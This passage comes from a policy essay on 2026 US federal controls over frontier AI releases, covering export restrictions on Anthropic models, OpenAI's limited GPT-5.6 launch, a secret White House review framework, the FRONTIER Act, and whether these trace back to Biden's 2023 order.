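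It came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, which Anthropic had worked on with the government. The classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic maintained throughout that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous, so it seems unlikely that the company would have accepted this tradeoff on its own.

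Anthropic also made four commitments. The most important was to give the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. The company also promised to report serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), supply staff and computing for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. It described these as a mix of existing practices and new offers, not as conditions for lifting the licence. But it announced them on the day the controls ended, after more than two weeks in which Commerce could have blocked foreign access to the company's best-selling new product. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

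### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce allowed some customers to use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and that it was limiting the launch "at their request". It had also told officials who the partners were.

OpenAI did this reluctantly. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI assessed the model as below the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Sam Altman called the request "bad news" on social media and said the company had been planning an open launch.

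His post appears in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, along with a line from Axios, which reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The wait was therefore short, about twelve days, but the case is important because OpenAI already had a date and a plan when officials asked it to change the plan, and the wider release followed once they were satisfied.

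No law required OpenAI to agree. It said that a limited preview was the strongest path to broader availability within weeks, which suggests that it expected an open launch to go worse. It did not say why. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had cut off foreign customers' access to a competitor's model three days after launch, and OpenAI's lawyers almost certainly knew about it.

### The unpublished framework

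The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not publish the document. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, although Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported the next day that they and Meta had not yet seen the details of the final version.

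Officials took a selected group of companies through it on 4 August, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who described it for Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, and defines neither condition clearly.
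- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them.
- During the 30-day review the model sits in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. This keeps the government out of training, but it puts the review at the point where a delay is most expensive, after the company has paid for the training and before it has announced anything.

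The definition bothered people in the industry. In September, one of them told Axios (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026) that it amounted to telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. The story's sources still didn't know how a company should approach the government or who would look at its model.

More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarised their complaint that the biggest laboratories know the rules while smaller and open-source developers have to guess. Critics of licensing had said since 2023 that it would favour the leading companies. Excluding open models partly addresses that criticism, but a start-up with a strong closed model would be worse off than under a published licensing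 law because it could not read the rules. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions that outsiders could not answer, starting with which models it covers.

### The dispute over the name

Adam Conner, who wrote that article, also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, in which he argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. The Cato Institute, Dean Ball and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agree with the Center on little else, but they have also called the arrangement licensing in effect. The White House and Sacks reply that the order rules out licensing, and an official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases.

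The two sides are partly talking about different things, so it helps to check each of the three episodes separately for the parts of a licence.

| Part of a licence | The order and its framework | Export controls, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Optional; a company can ask whether its model is covered | None before launch; the letter then required a licence | None known; OpenAI showed officials its plans |
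| Standard | A classified threshold for coverage; no known pass mark | None published | None published |
| Decision | Whether the model is covered, and a say in who gets early access | Letters imposing, easing and lifting the requirement | A request to limit the launch, then a reported green light |
| Power to refuse | None in the order | Yes, for foreign nationals | None that officials cited |
| Penalty for going ahead | None | Export-law penalties | None stated |

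The White House is right about its order. A company can ignore section 3 without breaking any law, and the disclaimer is accurate about that section. But the order does not forbid licensing, although its defenders claim it does. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed a licence under a different law.

That licence was formal rather than "de facto", since BIS told a company that it needed permission and later that it did not. The requirement legally covered only foreign nationals, so an American company that could reliably check nationality could have kept serving Americans. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so Americans lost access to the model too. A developer that verified every customer's citizenship would be less exposed to a similar requirement, but it would still lose its foreign market and perhaps some of its engineers.

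GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for de facto licensing. OpenAI changed the launch because officials asked, although no statute required it to, and then waited for them. However, it is unclear why OpenAI complied. It may have wanted goodwill while officials were still writing the framework. It may also have shared some of their concern, since it acknowledged that tests cannot capture every way someone might misuse a model.

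In July a congressman asked Kessler, the head of the export-control agency, whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that his agency had "tools at our disposal" to restrict how widely a model spreads, and that developers now knew it could use them on anyone who bypassed the order's process. Section 3 has no penalty of its own, but by Kessler's account his agency's powers could serve as one. That makes it difficult to call the framework simply voluntary, at least for a company with foreign customers.

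Another objection, made in an article on the legal site Just Security, is that a compulsory scheme would lack statutory authority. This is probably correct for a domestic release licence, and the doubts about the Fable letter suggest that even the export route is legally weak. But the objection doesn't show that the critics are wrong to call the arrangement licensing, since de facto licensing needs no legal basis, and Conner treats the missing authority as part of his complaint. The legal weakness matters more for how long the arrangement can last. If a court held that using a chatbot is not an export, Kessler would have much less to threaten with. Someone with a reason to sue would first have to take a case to judgment, and the big developers have so far preferred to negotiate.

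It is less certain whether all this amounts to a system. Two models were restricted over hacking in one month, which could have been a passing panic. However, the leading companies accepted the framework in August, and Anthropic promised early access to future models. It is hard to tell how often officials have asked a company to wait since then, because a company that delays a launch after a private conversation has no duty to announce it.

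The framework also lets officials help choose which organisations get a powerful model early, a new power that goes beyond ordinary licensing. A drug regulator decides whether a medicine can go on sale, but it does not help pick the first buyers. CNBC's two sources said that the administration was already dictating who got early access in July. Conner imagines the Republican National Committee getting a model before an election while its Democratic counterpart does not. He offers no evidence that anyone has tried this, but an outsider would struggle to detect it because the rules are unpublished.

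### Bills to put the power into law

Most critics of the government's methods in June do not object to it having some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wrote on the day it lost Fable that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and technically grounded. On 30 June it added that the rules should be written into regulation and apply equally to all frontier developers. Conner wants Congress to create a limited, temporary power to restrict models.

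The most detailed attempt is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same number as in Biden's order, and the duties grow with the company's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

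| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Every developer above the threshold | Publish a report with each new model; tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pass through a yearly independent audit |
| Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent | Also hire a government-licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

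The bill would require verifiers to hold a licence, but developers could train and launch models without asking anyone's permission. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, or $450 million over the life of a provisional order.

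The bill would give developers protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for ending it, justify it at a hearing if the developer asked, and defend it in court. It seems very unlikely that the Amazon report would have met the bill's definition of catastrophe, since weaker models could do the same things.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future Commerce Secretary could still use export controls by citing national security and military intelligence, as the June letter did. Conner's proposal would close this gap by requiring disclosure and court review for any restriction "regardless of the authority used". He calls the FRONTIER Act and another new bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to deal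 with some of these problems.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over safety disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this clause is aimed at state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By September the bill was still in the House committees that received it on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

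## Whether the 2026 controls grew out of the 2023 order

By the summer of 2026 the government had a say over which AI models companies could release, which is close to what some critics of Biden's 2023 order had feared. They had expected the order's reporting duties to lead to such control. If officials would have stepped in even without those duties, the critics correctly predicted where policy was heading but were wrong about the cause.

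Two governments facing the same technology often choose similar tools, so a resemblance between the 2026 controls and the 2023 order is weak evidence that the controls came from the order. Better evidence would be something that officials in 2026 took from the order, especially if they could not have got it elsewhere.

| | 2023 order | 2026 controls | What would point to descent |
|---|---|---|---|
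| Legal authority | The power to demand information in the Defense Production Act | Companies' consent, and export-control law for Fable and Mythos | Officials rely on the same Act, or on answers they obtained under it |
| Trigger | $10^{26}$ operations of training compute | A classified test of hacking ability; for Fable, a report that its safeguards had failed | Officials reuse the number or the definition |
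| Institutions | BIS collected reports and NIST wrote testing guidelines | The NSA decides which models are covered, CAISI tests models, and Commerce sent the export letter | The same people do the same work with more power |
| Stated reason | Many dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control | Hacking | Officials cite the order as a precedent |

### Law and trigger

The legal authorities have almost nothing in common. Trump's June order cites no particular statute as authority for its review framework, only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter that restricted Fable and Mythos cited a provision of the 2018 export-control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The Commerce Department took this method from its controls on chip exports. According to an article on the legal site Just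 Security, the department had fairly regularly sent such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes the letter as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. The House apparently thought that existing law did not cover such use. Commerce was therefore stretching export law in June 2026, and did not use the Defense Production Act precedent that Neil Chilson had warned about in 2024. The closest Biden-era precedent was the diffusion rule's licence requirement for model weights, which drew more on the chip controls than on the reporting duty.

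The companies' reports also could not have alerted anyone to Anthropic's Mythos model. BIS sent its questionnaire in January 2024, and the duty to report ended a year later. Anthropic announced Mythos more than two years after BIS sent the questionnaire.

The triggers are more closely related than they look. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model already listed hacking among its dangers, and Trump's order made it the only test. This might be an example of the habit route, but officials had reason to worry even without Biden's definition, because Anthropic itself considered its model too good at hacking to release.

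Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, bet on social media that officials were classifying the process to hide that they would not agree on a better threshold than $10^{26}$ operations. If he was right, Trump's framework kept the number from Biden's order, which would be the best evidence so far that the 2026 controls grew out of it. Outsiders can't check, because the threshold is secret. But David Sacks said that officials meant to cover only a leap in hacking ability like that of Mythos, and not each new version of an existing model. Officials could not use a compute threshold to distinguish the two, and Epoch AI had projected that about 30 notable models would have passed $10^{26}$ by the start of 2027.

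Officials also had a workable alternative to compute in tests of a model's hacking ability. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is unusually easy to test because a model either exploits a flaw or fails to, while people still dispute how to measure help with a biological weapon. The article rejects the view that Trump was quietly borrowing from Biden. A summary of it, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), calls the new benchmark a firmer basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order. The Just Security article favors compulsory review and describes the benchmark as scaffolding for it. If review does become compulsory, the move toward it will have started in 2026 rather than with the 2023 order.

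### Institutions and reasons

The testing body, CAISI, is the strongest link between the two periods. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often provided versions with weaker safeguards or none. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, these agreements built on those Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, which CAISI had since renegotiated to suit the new administration's priorities. A spokesperson described the older partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

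The institute's leadership changed, though that doesn't show whether its testers stayed. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. The administration dismissed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, after only days as director. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him in April 2026.

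Critics in 2023 described a route to licensing in which an agency with testers and guidelines would gain the power to refuse permission. This happened only in part. Commerce made the June decision on Fable, and the head of BIS pointed to CAISI when a congressman asked who had evaluated the risk. Under Trump's order, however, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, and Commerce is only consulted, through NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. CAISI was renamed after Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations among its duties.

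In the autumn, authority moved further from Commerce. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on a new body under the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members. Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House from the testing body, the institute's successor. If the plan goes ahead, it would be a better sign of institutional descent than the June order was.

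In his June order, Trump mentioned the earlier regime only to take credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" it had placed on developers. That is weak evidence against a link to the 2023 order, because a Republican president had little to gain by crediting Biden. Outside accounts also omit the 2023 order. An explanation in The Week's *AI* lists three causes of the shift: the shock of Mythos, new AI rules in other countries, and Sacks's loss of his White House post in March.

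### The case for continuity

Frazier and Rozenshtein make the best short argument for continuity. When the White House cancelled the May signing, they wrote that the proposed review "did not come out of nowhere". The review would have extended CAISI's existing testing agreements, mostly by adding coordination between agencies.

The argument that the 2026 controls grew out of the 2023 order can start earlier, with the AI Safety Institute that followed Biden's order. By the time Mythos appeared, two leading companies had been under agreements to show the government unreleased models for about 20 months. Thirty days of early access was therefore a modest request, and companies already had staff who knew how to arrange it. This fits Volokh's small-change mechanism well. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, presents the June order as the third stage of a policy that began with Trump's own AI order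 of 2019.

A reader can accept most of this and still doubt the original forecast, because the 2026 framework grew out of voluntary testing, not the compulsory reports. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation had recommended such voluntary collaboration in 2024 as the alternative to those reports. Adam Thierer and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance were closer to the mark than most, since both had worried that NIST's voluntary work would become regulation.

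### The case for a fresh start

The timing makes the announcement of Mythos a more likely cause of the 2026 controls than the 2023 order. For more than 14 months after Trump revoked Biden's order, his administration took no steps towards federal control over releases. Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026, and Trump signed his own order about eight weeks later. The reporting duty was not in force at any point in this period, and the rule that would have made it permanent had never taken effect.

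Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* concludes that sufficiently capable models force a national-security response, whoever is in office. "Inevitable" is too strong, since phone calls on a single morning nearly stopped the order. But the argument explains why an administration that disliked regulation acted at all better than a theory based on Biden's reporting requirements does. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of Trump's methods, concedes that another administration might have treated Mythos similarly.

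The June letter could have gone out much as it did even if Biden had never signed Executive Order 14110. Anthropic would probably still have built Mythos. Commerce would still have had the 2018 export statute and its practice of writing letters to chip companies, and the Pentagon would still have been quarrelling with Anthropic. Rozenshtein writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls and that officials reportedly had no plans to impose them on comparable models.

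The voluntary framework seems less likely to have arisen without the order. Several companies had already promised the White House in 2023 to take safety measures, and Britain had its own testing institute, so an American one might have appeared anyway. If it hadn't, officials would have had fewer people able to judge a model. They might have hesitated to intervene, or they might have relied on Amazon's report alone and kept Fable offline for longer. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers thought Fable's safeguards were very strong. Biden's legacy may therefore have helped create the conditions for the one formal licence requirement and also helped end it.

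A simple calculation shows how much someone would have to believe to give the order most of the credit. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the government would control some releases by the end of 2026, given that Biden signed his order, and $p_0$ the chance if he had not. Assuming the order never made control less likely, the probability that it was needed for the control that did arrive is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

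If the chance of the 2026 controls was 80% with the order ($p_1$) and 72% without it ($p_0$), the chance that the order was necessary for them is 10%. With $p_1$ at 80%, the order was more likely than not to have been necessary only if $p_0$ was below 40%. These numbers are guesses, but Mythos and the export statute would have existed without the order, so a $p_0$ that low is hard to believe. The reporting duty's own contribution must be smaller still, because the testing agreements account for most of the visible continuity between the order and the controls.

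### What the forecasters said in 2026

Thierer judged Trump's June order by the same standard he had applied to Biden. He accepted that it stopped short of formal licensing, but mocked its "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'", according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. He thought such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI, possibly including its outputs. Ten days later Commerce restricted Fable, and his institute attacked that too. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only when there is something physical to track, such as a crate of chips with serial numbers.

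In RealClearMarkets, David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance accused Biden of seizing AI by the throat but called Trump's aims sound. Still, he doubted that a company dependent on government contracts could really opt out of a voluntary programme, citing the administration's pursuit of Anthropic. Other free-market groups had similar views. In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews praised the rejection of licensing but worried that voluntary cooperation would become an unofficial system of government. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout feared a de facto gatekeeper that would favour the largest companies.

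Chilson was milder about the new order than he had been about Biden's. He welcomed the disclaimer about licensing and the cut from 90 days to 30, and thought the order might improve on the informal arrangements already in place. He also found two gaps, because the order sets no firm deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered or to give their views on which partners may have it after the 30 days. His change of tone is defensible, because in 2024 he objected to a compulsory duty under a statute that he thought did not allow it, and the new order does not compel developers to do anything.

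Andrew Ng moved further towards accepting controls. In 2023 he had feared that exaggerated claims of danger would lead to licensing. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he called the June order "a close call" but a reasonable compromise, and thanked Sacks for helping to moderate it. He now thought the danger was real, because attackers could use a model like Mythos before defenders had repaired their software, though he expected defenders to gain in the long run. He still worried about excessive regulation, citing American states that require hundreds of hours of training for a licence to braid hair. Ng published this in the week of the signing, before the Fable letter, so it does not show what he thought of later events. The same limit applies to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, which concluded from the order that the administration had little appetite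 for regulation.

Sacks was less consistent. In May he had warned Trump that voluntary review could turn into de facto licensing. After the signing he conceded that bureaucratic mission creep is always a danger, but did not believe Trump would allow it. When Commerce imposed a licence requirement that month, he defended it as a last resort against a company that had refused to fix or withdraw its model, according to Rozenshtein. Trusting Trump to prevent mission creep does not protect against what a later president might do, and critics had made the same objection to Biden's order.

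Ball made the plainest claim of vindication, but he traced the licensing to Trump's order, not Biden's. When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would really create involuntary licensing. Weeks later, on 26 June, after the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that this analysis "has proven correct". He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Ball was about to join OpenAI but said the views were his own, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*.

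Transformer claimed victory for the people who had always wanted regulation. It quoted Marc Andreessen, whose firm had organised the 2023 protest letter, as an example of someone who thought models would never become dangerous enough to need special rules. Those quotations predate Mythos, so they do not show what he thought of the 2026 controls.

The Center for American Progress called Biden's two main sets of rules, on AI developers and cloud companies, "small in comparison" with what Trump's administration had assembled. This is plainly true of the power to stop a release, which Biden's order did not contain and Commerce used in June 2026. It is less true of legal compulsion. A developer that ignored Biden's reporting duty risked a fine or prison, while one that ignores section 3 of Trump's order breaks no law, though Commerce may send it a letter.
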